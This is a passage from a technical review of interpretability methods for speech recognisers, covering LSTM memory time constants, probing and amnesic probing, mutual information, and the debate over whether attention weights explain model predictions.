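The equation holds if the time constants follow an inverse gamma distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. Mahto and colleagues trained a three-layer LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text, and found a distribution of this kind. More than 90% of the units had time constants under 10 words, and the longest reached about 150. They then trained the same network on artificial text that kept the original's word-pair frequencies but had no structure over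 longer ranges. That network's time constants clustered around half a word. Only the training text differed, so training evidently adjusts the gates to the range of dependence in the data.

Ten words span many more time steps in a speech model. Words in the French recordings of Mohebbi and colleagues last 369 milliseconds on average, so ten words take up about 370 frames of 10 milliseconds. A cell would need a forget gate of 0.997 to have a time constant that long.

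In another model, Mahto and colleagues fixed the gate biases of the first two layers by hand, giving some units time constants of thousands of words. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next word, fell from 61.4 to 59.7. Most of the gain was on words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text. They then sorted the 1,150 units of the second layer by time constant and set the output of 50 at a time to zero. Predictions of rare words worsened most when they removed units with time constants of 20 to 300 words, and predictions of the most common words worsened most when they removed the fastest units.

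This ablation shows that the model uses its slow units, but not how old the useful information in them was, because zeroing a slow unit also removes whatever entered it one word ago. Determining that age would require changing only the old content of the units, or only the old input.

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, measured speed without relying on the gate formula. They cut single cells out of trained LSTMs, fed each one an input that jumped from 0 to 1, and timed how long its output took to settle. Isolating a cell this way removes the routes between cells in Livi's equation. None of their four data sets was speech. They also removed cells one at a time from the full networks and compared the damage with the size of each cell's response. In the networks trained on handwritten digits and on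 carbon dioxide levels, removing cells with larger responses did more damage. They did not compare the damage with settling time, so whether slow cells matter more than fast ones remains untested.

### Pictures of memory in speech recognisers

*Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (2016) compared LSTMs with gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which a single gate replaces the input and forget gates. The researchers trained recognisers with one to six layers of 512 units on 37,318 utterances from the Wall Street Journal corpus of read newspaper text. With the same number of layers, GRUs made slightly fewer errors than LSTMs. For example, the four-layer GRU had a word error rate of 9.32%, against 9.67% for the four-layer LSTM. To find out why, the researchers plotted the values in the cells rather than the gates. An earlier speech study had examined the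 gates and found that input and forget gates are correlated.

Cell values were collected from 50 random units per layer over 500 utterances. Most LSTM values lay near zero, with a few above 10 or below −10, while GRU values clustered near −1 and +1. A plot of these values shows how the two networks encode information but not how long they retain it.

To examine how the cell vectors change over time, they used t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. Plotted frame by frame, the vectors for one utterance formed a smooth path for the LSTM and a jagged one for the GRU, although the GRU's path became smoother in higher layers. They concluded that the LSTM has the longer memory, since a long memory averages out whatever is new in each frame.

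Speech changes gradually, so a network that copied the current frame would also trace a fairly smooth path. Both networks processed the same utterance, which partly answers this objection. But the networks encode information differently, and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances. According to the paper, only the topology of these plots matters, so smoothness is a doubtful measure.

The third experiment gives firmer evidence because it altered the input. The researchers inserted a stretch of noise into an utterance and plotted how much it changed each cell's value over time. The difference lasted almost to the end of the utterance in some LSTM cells, even in the top layer, but only a few frames in the GRU. The LSTM's state is therefore sensitive to much older sound than the GRU's, at least when that sound is noise. However, the plot shows only changes in cells, which may not affect the words the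 model outputs.

The plots led to two modifications. The first is a "lazy update", in which the top LSTM layer produces its output before it updates its cell, as a GRU does. The second adds direct connections alongside the gated units.

| Change | Network | Layers | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy update | LSTM | 1 | 10.96% | 10.18% |
| Lazy update | LSTM | 2 | 9.97% | 9.48% |
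| Lazy update | LSTM | 4 | 9.67% | 9.10% |
| Direct connections | LSTM | 4 | 9.67% | 9.53% |
| Direct connections | LSTM | 6 | 9.47% | 9.33% |
| Direct connections | GRU | 4 | 9.32% | 9.23% |
| Direct connections | GRU | 6 | 9.32% | 9.10% |

The lazy update also made the LSTM's path more jagged, and the researchers suggest that a shorter memory helps because phones typically last no more than 50 frames. The modified network had a lower error rate in all seven comparisons, but the paper gives only one error rate per network and doesn't estimate how much it would vary between training runs. The lazy update also changes the order of computation as well as the length of the memory. A cleaner test of their explanation would be to cap the forget gates without changing that order and see whether errors still fell.

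In *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) plot every hidden unit at every time step and training stage. They report that summaries of the plots agree with results from probes and from ablations of single time steps, and with estimates of the information that the hidden state shares with the label. Their networks processed recordings of nerve cells and human movement, so the agreement may not hold for speech.

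### Information shared with an earlier frame

Time constants describe single cells, and mutual information can describe the whole state. It compares how often a state and an earlier frame occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$I(h_t; x_{t-k}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h_t, x_{t-k})}{p(h_t)\,p(x_{t-k})}\right]$$

The result is in bits and is zero only if the state contains no information about the frame. It includes information in any form, such as the signs that two cells pass back and forth.

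Speech inflates this number because neighbouring frames are alike. In the idealised speech used earlier, a network that only copied the current frame still shared 0.3 bits with the frame five steps back. The remedy is to count only what the state reveals about the old frame beyond what the frames since then already reveal:

$$I(h_t; x_{t-k} \mid x_{t-k+1}, \dots, x_t)$$

This is the conditional mutual information. It is zero for the copying network, because the state adds no information beyond the current frame. By comparison, if a network stores the frame from five steps back, plus noise with a tenth of the frame's variance, its state shares 1.7 bits with that frame, and 0.8 bits remain after conditioning. The other 0.9 bits are stored in the state, but the later frames contain them too. Conditioning can therefore understate what the memory holds, and it gives zero when everything in the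 memory also appears in more recent sound.

In a network that runs only forwards, a positive conditional value proves that the state depends on something older than the intervening frames, but not necessarily on frame $t-k$. A network that stored only frame $t-k-1$ would also share information with frame $t-k$. In a bidirectional network, the state also depends on later frames, which may contain information about frame $t-k$, so the condition must include them too.

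Mutual information also doesn't depend on the scale of a value. If forget gates shrink a value to a thousandth of its original size, and nothing else enters the cell, the remainder still identifies the original exactly. A cell with a short time constant can therefore have high mutual information with a distant frame. In a network without noise, the mutual information between continuous values can be infinite. Researchers have to add noise or round the values to get a finite number, and the result then depends on how much noise they add or how coarsely they round.

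Estimating any of these quantities from recordings is hard. The obvious method sorts the values into bins and counts how often each combination occurs. A frame with 40 values, each sorted into high or low, has about a trillion possible combinations, but an hour of speech contains only 360,000 frames. The state of a 512-unit layer has vastly more combinations, and conditioning on five frames adds another 200 values. If every frame and every state in that hour falls into its own bin, the method returns 18.5 bits even if frames and states are unrelated. With a thousand hours, the same error would grow to 28 bits.

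A more practical approach is to ask about something simpler than a whole frame, such as whether the previous phone was voiced. A probe trained to predict this property $y$ from the state gives a lower limit on the information:

$$I(h_t; y) \ge H(y) - \text{average error of the probe in bits}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and the error is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe assigns to the right answer on new recordings. If voiced and unvoiced phones were equally common, $H(y)$ would be 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.4 bits would show that the state carries at least 0.6 bits about voicing. A second probe, which receives only the intervening frames, is used to estimate what the state adds to them. If its error were 0.5 bits, and adding the state lowered it to 0.4, the state would contribute about 0.1 bits beyond what those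 frames provide. Most of the apparent memory would then have come from the recent sound. The difference is only an estimate, because either probe may have learned its task badly.

### Finding the units that relay information

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, use mutual information to find individual units that carry a fact from input to output. For a group of hidden units $Y_R$, they compute the information that the input, the output and the group all share and that the remaining units $Y_0$ do not contain:

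$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}}; Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

Even a network with 12 units has 4,096 possible groups of units, so the algorithm starts with all of them and removes one at a time, always the one whose removal loses the least information. The order of removal ranks the units from least to most important as an "information relay".

The study tested plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 12 units. In one task the network received readings from three sensors and had to report whether each was above or below average. In the other it had to report the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. The answer was due one to five steps after the input ended. Twenty networks of each kind reached at least 98% accuracy in every condition.

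Hintze and colleagues tested their relays by ablation. Once all the input had arrived, they set the highest-ranked units for one fact to zero and measured accuracy on all three facts. In all three kinds of network and on both tasks, accuracy fell more for the fact those units relayed than for the other two. The separation was incomplete, since many units carried more than one fact, and removing large groups of units reduced accuracy on all three.

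They followed the relays over time and found that information in GRUs and LSTMs settled within about three steps and then mostly stayed in the same units. In plain recurrent networks trained with a fixed delay, information kept moving from unit to unit. This movement largely disappeared when the delay varied during training, so it depends on the task as well as the architecture. Where information does keep moving, one unit's behaviour over time is a poor guide to how long the whole network retains a fact. This may apply to full-size speech models, since the main version of Deep Speech 2 discussed below uses plain recurrent units.

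In these tasks, the network only has to retain three independent binary facts, which have eight possible combinations. The relevant facts in speech cannot be listed so briefly, and speech cues are correlated. Applying the method to a recogniser would require choosing a few discrete facts, such as whether an article is singular or plural, and estimating information in hundreds of dimensions at every step of the ranking.

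### Probes of recurrent recognisers

Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, studied two speech recognisers based on Deep Speech 2. The larger has two convolutional layers and seven bidirectional layers of plain recurrent units, and the smaller "light" version has five bidirectional LSTM layers. They froze both models, ran the TIMIT recordings through them, and trained a small network, or probe, to predict the phone at each frame from one layer's vectors. There were 60 possible phones, and always guessing the most common one would have been right 7.25% of the time.

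In the larger model, phone classification accuracy rose after the first convolution, dropped sharply after the second, and climbed again to 33.7% at the fifth recurrent layer before declining. The light model's best layer, its third LSTM layer, reached 37.8%, although that model had a higher word error rate (15% against 12%). Higher phone classification accuracy at a layer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model transcribes better.

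Belinkov and Glass suggest that the top layers contain less information about the current phone because they are more sensitive to distant information, such as the spelling of the whole word. Their probe can't confirm this because it tested only for the current phone, and a layer could lose that information without gaining any about the past. Some of the drop also came from the set-up, in which each convolution halved the number of time steps, blurring the phone boundaries and leaving the probe with fewer training examples. The declines were smaller when they ran the convolutions without halving the time steps.

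Two of their results bear on context. Giving the probe the vectors on either side of the current one raised its accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, so the information about a phone is spread over several time steps. Although most classes of sound were harder to identify from the fifth recurrent layer than from the spectrogram, affricates such as the *ch* in *church* were easier. A *ch* begins like a *t* and ends like a *sh*, and a single frame can't contain both parts, but the recurrent layers had apparently combined them.

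Measuring memory requires a probe that predicts a phone other than the current one. Recent work by Choi and colleagues on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM comes closest. It found separate directions for the voicing of the previous, current and next phone, but those models are Transformers. In any model, a probe's success on the previous phone could have three sources. The network may have carried the information forward. The current frame may contain traces of the previous sound, because the speaker's tongue is still moving away from it. Or the previous phone may be predictable from the current one, as in English, where the *ng* sound of *sing* nearly always follows a short vowel. A second probe trained on the raw sound of the current phone would capture the last two sources, so only the accuracy that the model's vector adds beyond this second probe could be due to memory.

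### Erasing what a probe finds

Information that really did travel from an earlier phone may still play no part in the transcript. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the property that the probe found and letting the rest of the network continue. If a linear probe reads the property along a direction $w$, the experimenter subtracts that part of the vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

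A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so the experimenter repeats the deletion until no linear probe does better than guessing. Because any deletion may disturb the network a little, the experimenter also deletes an equal number of random directions for comparison. If the targeted deletions degrade the transcript no more than the random ones do, the network probably made little use of the property in that form. The *Probing Classifiers* survey describes a text-model experiment that followed this logic and found that some easily recovered properties mattered little.

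Recurrent networks are well suited to this test because, in an LSTM that runs only forwards, everything retained from before a given frame passes through the vectors $c$ and $h$ of its layers. In *Elle a perdu les livres*, an experimenter could erase the grammatical number of the article *les* from all of these vectors just before *livres* begins, and the network would have no other copy of the earlier sound. Erasing it from $h$ alone would not be enough, because the next update would restore it from $c$. Even after erasure from both, a nonlinear trace could survive, since the procedure removes only what a linear probe can read.

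The two-frame networks described earlier show when erasure works and when it fails. If the frames are independent and the output ignores the first, erasing the first frame from the state correctly leaves the output unchanged. If the frames are correlated and the state contains only the second, a probe can recover the first only through its correlation with the second. Erasing what the probe found then removes the second frame and ruins the output, even though the output never depended on the first.

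The same confusion can arise with the French plural. In *Les livres sont rouges*, a bidirectional recogniser may take the plural from the verb, but a probe trained to identify the article from the vector for *livres* would still succeed, because the article and verb agree in number. If erasing the direction the probe uses removes the final *s* from the transcript, the *s* depended on the plural being represented in that vector. Only changing the audio can show whether the plural came from the article.

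## What attention weights show

Cross-attention weights, plotted with the text down one side and time along the other, usually form a bright diagonal line. The weights apply to the encoder's vectors, which can contain information from anywhere in the recording. So if the row for *livres* also had a bright spot over *les*, that wouldn't be enough to conclude that the model used the article to spell the noun.

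### Cross-attention as alignment

Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN*, built one of the first recognisers of this kind. A bidirectional recurrent encoder turns the frames into vectors $h_i$. Before each output $o$, a small network $a$ compares the decoder's state $s_{o-1}$ with every $h_i$, and the results become weights:

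$$\alpha_{o,i} = \frac{d(i - m_{o-1})\, \exp(a(s_{o-1}, h_i))}{\sum_k d(k - m_{o-1})\, \exp(a(s_{o-1}, h_k))} \qquad c_o = \sum_i \alpha_{o,i}\, h_i$$

Here $m_{o-1}$ is the average position of the previous row's weights, and $d$ is a learned function of the distance from $m_{o-1}$. The decoder predicts the next phone from $c_o$ and its own state.

Chorowski and colleagues added $d$ because the model had trouble distinguishing similar sounds. When the same phones occurred more than once in an utterance, the weights spread over all the occurrences. With $d$, and a training penalty for moving backwards, each row had a single narrow peak that moved forward. The learned function favoured frames about four steps after the previous position and strongly suppressed earlier ones. The diagonal was therefore partly a result of how they trained the network.

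Chorowski and colleagues reported a phone error rate of 18.57% on TIMIT from a single network that they called a proof of concept. The rate rose only to 18.61% when the decoder simply took the most probable phone at each step, whereas an older hybrid system's rate rose from 18.79% to 33.00% under the same restriction. They took this as a sign that the network learns to align sound and text. But a decoder could predict the next phone with equal confidence by putting its attention weight on any frame whose vector identifies that phone, even if the sound occurred elsewhere.

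In *Acoustic-to-Word Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Palaskar and Metze (2018) compared attention peaks with word boundaries. Their recogniser outputs whole words, and its encoder of six bidirectional LSTM layers produces one vector for every 40 milliseconds. They trained it on telephone conversations without giving it any word boundaries. For each word, they took the frame with the largest attention weight and measured its distance from the boundary in a human-annotated alignment. They used only the utterances that the model transcribed perfectly, which were 39% of the total and contained 171,073 words.

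On the test set, the average distance was −0.01 frames, with a standard deviation of 2.0, when the last word of each utterance was excluded. Including the last words raised the standard deviation to 10.5, because their weights were often spread out. The paper doesn't make clear whether these frames last 10 or 40 milliseconds, so the smaller deviation could be 20 or 80 milliseconds, either of which is short compared with most words.

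The attention peaks were near the ends of words. Palaskar and Metze suggest that the encoder uses later sound to detect where the next word begins, and that the vector at that point contains the most information about the word just finished. They add that their attention mechanism, which computes each row of weights partly from the previous row, pushes the peaks later. They did not test either explanation, but they examined the vectors at the peaks. The nearest neighbours of a vector for *see* were all vectors for *see*, while those of a vector for *did* included vectors for *just* and *tell*. A single vector could therefore often identify a word that had lasted many frames.

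A simple encoder shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds up the sound of each word frame by frame and starts again at zero when the next word begins. Only the vector at the word's last frame contains the whole word, so a good decoder puts all its weight there. The attention map then marks a single instant, although changing any frame of the word would change the output. In general, the effect of frame $x_k$ on what the decoder receives has two parts:

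$$\frac{\partial c_o}{\partial x_k} = \sum_i \alpha_{o,i} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_k} + \sum_i h_i \frac{\partial \alpha_{o,i}}{\partial x_k}$$

The first sum is the frame's effect on the encoder's vectors, and the second is its effect on the weights. An attention map contains only the weights $\alpha_{o,i}$, so a frame with no weight can still matter a great deal through its effect on other frames' vectors. A frame with all the weight may matter little if its vector mostly describes sound from elsewhere. If the row for *livres* has one peak at the end of the noun, the map doesn't show whether the model used *les*. The encoder may already have carried the plural there, or the model may have ignored the article.

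Wang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Attention Mechanism of End-to-End Speech Recognition Using Decision Trees*, trained decision trees to predict from up to eight earlier rows whether each weight in a row would be high or low. Accuracy was around 80% for most positions and stopped improving beyond four earlier rows. They concluded that attention depends mainly on earlier attention and not on the encoder and decoder states. However, the trees received only earlier rows, so the experiment didn't compare the two influences. Any peak that moves steadily through a recording can be predicted from its last few positions, whatever causes the movement.

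### Global, vertical and diagonal heads

Self-attention produces a square map for every head, with a row for each time step and a column for each step that may receive weight. Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, sorted such maps into three types. They trained three 12-layer Transformers to reconstruct hidden stretches of a spectrogram, which were three, six or nine steps long depending on the model. They then scored each head on three measures, averaged over many utterances:

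$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_q H(\alpha_q) \qquad V = -H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_q \alpha_q\Big) \qquad D = -\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{q,k} |q-k|\,\alpha_{qk}$$

Here $\alpha_q$ is the row of weights for step $q$, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal and zero when one step has all the weight. A global head has flat rows and a high $G$. A vertical head gives the same few steps most of the weight in every row, so even the average of its rows has low entropy. A diagonal head puts its weight close to the current step. Three extreme heads on a recording of only four steps have these scores, with entropy in bits:

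| Where each step puts its weight | Global score G | Vertical score V | Diagonal score D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on all four steps | 2 | −2 | −0.31 |
| All on the first step | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| All on itself | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Since the measures use different scales, Yang and colleagues ranked all the heads on each measure and assigned every head to the type in which it ranked highest.

Some diagonal heads had a narrow band of weight that was always shifted to one side of the current step. The shift was larger in models that had to fill longer gaps, perhaps because useful information was further away. Other diagonal maps consisted of square blocks whose edges seemed to follow phone boundaries. To check this, Yang and colleagues picked one such head from each model by eye and used its map to divide TIMIT recordings into phones. On a scale that penalises both missed and extra boundaries,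 the heads scored between 78.2 and 80.0, compared with 76.7 for the same procedure applied to MFCCs. This advantage is small, given that the heads were chosen because their maps seemed to follow phone boundaries.

For the vertical and global heads, one study added up the attention weight between each pair of phones and compared it with the amount expected from how often the pair occurs. Some heads gave more weight than expected to silence, to the same phone as the current one, or to hissing sounds such as *s* and *sh*. Others systematically gave less than expected to silence or hissing sounds.

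These maps show where the weight goes, and Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters by setting the weights of whole heads to zero. They ranked the heads by each score, removed them in that order, and measured how well the final vectors supported spectrogram reconstruction, phone classification and speaker recognition. Removing the 24 most diagonal heads sharply reduced performance on all three tasks. Removing vertical heads mainly hurt speaker recognition, and removing global heads had the least effect. Phone classification improved without vertical or global heads, so the information these heads brought in from distant steps seems to have obscured the current phone. More than half of the heads could be removed without reducing performance.

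Ranking heads by their largest attention weight kept some that had large weights but no recognisable pattern, and removed others that put little weight on particular phones and mattered for recognising speakers. Large weights were therefore an unreliable guide even to which heads were important. None of the three tasks was transcription, so a head that hardly mattered for them might still affect the words a recogniser outputs.

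### Similar weights, different values

Audhkhasi, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked how much the heads of a recogniser duplicate each other. Their Conformer had 17 layers of 8 heads, and they trained it as a transducer on LibriSpeech. For each pair of heads $m$ and $n$ in a layer, they took the cosine similarity between the two heads' weights at each time step and averaged it over the recording to get $d(m,n)$. A layer's score is

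$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{m,n}\big(d(m,n) - I(m,n)\big)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of heads and $I(m,n)$ is 1 when a head is paired with itself and 0 otherwise. Zero means that the heads are unrelated. They computed the same score for the heads' queries, keys, values and outputs.

Summed over all layers, the score was 6.37 for the attention weights, 0.13 for the value vectors and 0.19 for the heads' outputs. If every layer and pair contributed equally, the cosine similarity between two heads would be about 0.65 for their attention weights and about 0.09 for their value vectors. Audhkhasi and colleagues concluded that different heads often focus on the same frames.

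Two heads with identical maps do not necessarily do the same job. If both have the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, their joint contribution to the layer is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\left(v_j^1 W_O^1 + v_j^2 W_O^2\right)$$

which is what a single head with value vectors twice as long would contribute. The second map looks redundant, but deleting that head could remove information that the first doesn't carry.

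The gap between 6.37 and 0.13 exaggerates the contrast, though. Attention weights are never negative, and any two heads with flat rows have nearly identical maps. But the value vectors of different heads don't share a coordinate system. Rotating one head's value vectors and reversing the rotation in its output matrix would leave the layer's computation unchanged, but could greatly change their similarity to another head's values. Low similarity therefore doesn't prove that the values contain different information.

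Audhkhasi and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for similar attention weights. The weights' similarity score fell from about 6 to 0.4, while the word error rate on the harder LibriSpeech test set fell from 5.2% to 5.1%. Models with very different attention weights can evidently perform the same task with almost the same accuracy. That comparison is between two separately trained models, and researchers working on text have asked whether a single model could give the same answer with different attention weights.

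### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify texts, answer questions about them or compare two sentences. In these models, a bidirectional LSTM processes the words, one attention layer takes a weighted average of its states, and the model predicts from that average. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and replacing them with substantially different weights should change the prediction.

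"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average agreement between attention and gradients was 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the data set and class. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it was 0.48 to 0.84. The gradient and deletion rankings also agreed more with each other than either did with the attention ranking.

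"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes the example of a negative film review in which the largest attention weight was on the word *waste*. Other weights, concentrated on *was*, gave virtually the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

The difference between the two encoders points to the same problem that causes the word-end peaks in speech. The LSTM's state at *was* can contain the verdict of the whole review, so moving the weight there need not change what the output layer receives. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from treating a weight on a state as a weight on the word at that position. Tutek and Šnajder made this point about recurrent states and tried to remove the cause. In one version, they penalized the distance between each hidden state and its own word's vector during training, and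 in another they required the model to recover masked words. They report that keeping states close to their words made attention a more credible explanation.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights rank the states correctly, leaving aside the mixing of words. They deleted states at the attention layer, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and recomputed the prediction. Their main models classify documents using attention over sentences. In these models, deleting the state with the largest weight changed the decision when deleting a random state did not for 7.6% to 12.2% of test documents, depending on the data set. It was much rarer for only the random deletion to change the decision. For 84% to 90% of documents, neither deletion changed it.

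Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. They therefore also deleted states in order of weight until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. Ordering by weight usually required fewer deletions than a random order. Ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight did better still. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, it required fewer deletions than ordering by weight for more than half of the test cases.

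A model with a linear output shows why a weight alone is not enough. If the score is $y = w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, state $i$ contributes

$$\alpha_i\,(w \cdot h_i)$$

A state with an attention weight of 0.6 contributes nothing to the output if its vector is orthogonal to $w$, and a state with a weight of 0.1 could still determine the output. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ measures the factor $w \cdot h_i$, which the attention map omits. Methods that measure the length of the weighted value vectors, or set those vectors to zero, also account for the content of the states.

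Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped the attention weights without regard to the parameters that compute them, treating each weight as free to vary by itself. The swaps therefore showed which weights would preserve the output layer's prediction, but not whether the network would produce those weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to keep the predictions but change the weights, the models seldom arrived at such alternatives. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights doesn't invalidate the first.

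Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this training experiment settles much. The new model had to copy the old model's confidence on every text, including where the old model was wrong, which would push it towards the same patterns and probably similar weights. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which researchers trained models to keep their attention away from chosen words with little loss of accuracy. Training can therefore produce misleading weights, at least when someone intends it to.

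Ordinary training can also produce misleading attention weights. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) used classification problems in which only one segment of the input determines the answer, so they knew where the attention should have gone. Some of the models they trained were accurate even though their attention did not identify that segment. Attention identified it better when training encouraged the model to concentrate its weights on few segments. These results weaken Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence, which relied on misleading weights being unusual in trained models. They do not affect the objection to the swapped weights, but the swap was only one part of the case against attention.

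The survey *Order in the Court* (2021) reports a more practical objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods already score the inputs directly. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need testing, for example by ablation.

The text results apply most directly to speech recognisers with the same architecture, such as those of Chorowski and of Palaskar and Metze, which also use attention over bidirectional recurrent states. But a text classifier gives one answer per document, whereas a recogniser has to produce dozens of different words from the same encoder vectors. Shuffling the weights in a recogniser would probably harm the output far more, because the weights help determine which word comes next. Even if it did, that would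 show only that the weights matter for selecting a vector, not which sounds influenced that vector.

### Different weights with the same output

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), however, Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved mathematically that for long enough inputs, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output from a head.

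Take a head with three frames whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the output is

$$0.67 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 2 + 0.09 \times 3 = 1.42$$

Adding 0.12 to each outer weight and subtracting 0.24 from the middle one gives weights of 0.79, 0 and 0.21, and the output is still 1.42. Weights of 0.58, 0.42 and 0 also give 1.42. The middle frame's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.42 without changing the output, provided each outer weight changes by half as much in the opposite direction.

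The same reasoning works for Whisper, with its 1,500 encoder vectors and 64-dimensional values. Write one row of weights as $\alpha$ and a change to it as $\delta$. The output stays the same if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{1500} \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{1500} \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition says that the changes cancel out in the weighted sum of value vectors. Since each vector has 64 components, this amounts to at most 64 independent equations. The second keeps the total weight at 1 and adds one more. With 1,500 unknowns and at most 65 equations, the solutions form a space of at least

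$$1500 - 64 - 1 = 1435$$

dimensions. The weights must also stay at or above zero. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these 1,435 directions is allowed. A model without padding that produces a vector every 20 milliseconds would have at least 435 such directions for ten seconds of speech. The guarantee disappears only for recordings of 65 vectors or fewer, which is 1.3 seconds.

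Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of each row of attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the rest effective attention. They tested this on BERT, a Transformer trained on text, with inputs of up to 128 tokens. Raw and effective attention were perfectly correlated for short inputs, but the correlation fell as inputs got longer. BERT's middle layers put a lot of weight on the marker that separates sentences, and earlier researchers had suspected that this weight did nothing. The peak at the marker disappeared in the effective attention.

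The number 1,435 is a count of the directions in which the weights can move, and doesn't measure how far they can move. If a row puts 0.97 of its weight on one frame, much of that weight can move elsewhere only if some mixture of other value vectors nearly reproduces that frame's vector, and such a mixture may not exist. Brunner and colleagues note that when a single frame has all the weight, there may be no alternative set of weights. Sharply peaked cross-attention may therefore be much closer to unique than the count suggests, whereas a flat self-attention row has far more room to change.

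Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected instead, in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, that the proof starts from existing weights and ignores how the head computes them. Before the softmax, the scores for all pairs of time steps form a matrix that is the product of queries and keys. If each query and key has 64 components, the matrix has a rank of at most 64, meaning that every row is a linear combination of the same 64 or fewer rows. The model can produce an alternative map only if some score matrix within that rank limit yields it.

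Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they used Brunner's method to construct 1,000 alternative maps, then calculated the scores each map would require. In every case, the score matrix had a higher rank than the head could produce. But the alternatives were random, and random matrices almost never have low rank, so the test could easily have missed alternatives that the head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues present the link between smaller keys and more nearly unique weights as a conjecture, and accept that attention weights can still be non-unique.

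If the keys stay fixed, the 64 components of a head's query determine a whole row of 1,500 attention weights. The head's value sum also has 64 components, so a small change to the query will generally change the sum. Unless something else in the model changes too, the row can't move in most of the 1,435 directions that would leave the sum unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed longer value vectors, but each vector would need at least 1,499 components to guarantee unique weights over 1,500 frames.

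In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that the formal case against attention is wrong. They modified effective attention so that each row still sums to 1, and claimed to prove that its weights are never negative, which would make it a proper distribution over the input. The three-frame head is a counterexample, because with original weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their formula gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Their experiments don't depend on that claim. They report that replacing one row of modified weights with another changes the model's predictions, as expected if the modification removes only what has no effect.

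Non-uniqueness is also only limited evidence about use, because the alternative weights give the same output only while the value vectors stay the same. In the three-frame head, suppose a change in the sound raises the middle value from 2 to 5. With the original weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the output rises from 1.42 to 2.14. With the alternative weights of 0.79, 0 and 0.21, it stays at 1.42. The trained model has only one of these rows of weights, and if the weights don't change, that row determines how strongly the head responds to a change in any frame's value vector. But the weight on *les* doesn't show whether the value vector there contains the plural, or whether later layers use it to spell *livres*.

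## Tests that change the surrounding speech

An experimenter can test whether *les* affects how a recogniser processes *livres* by keeping the sound of the noun, changing the sound around it, and comparing the model's responses. If the response to *livres* changes, the surrounding sound influenced it, whether through a recurrent state, an attention layer or a convolution. Agreement between article and noun can mislead a probe, but it can't produce a change here, because the experimenter alters the article and keeps the noun. But altered speech may be unlike anything in the training data, and a network can respond differently for that reason alone.

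### Cutting off the past

Tang and Glass made the simplest change, which is to remove everything before a certain point. They wanted to know which of two kinds of function an LSTM learns. A Markov function of order $\kappa$ computes each output from the latest $\kappa$ frames:

$$y_t = f(x_{t-\kappa+1}, \dots, x_t)$$

A recursive function computes it from a memory $m_t$ of fixed size, which it updates at every frame:

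$$y_t = f(m_t) \qquad m_i = g(m_{i-1}, x_i)$$

A recursive function can compute anything a Markov function can, since its memory can hold the latest $\kappa$ frames. It can also compute the running sum mentioned earlier, which no Markov function can.

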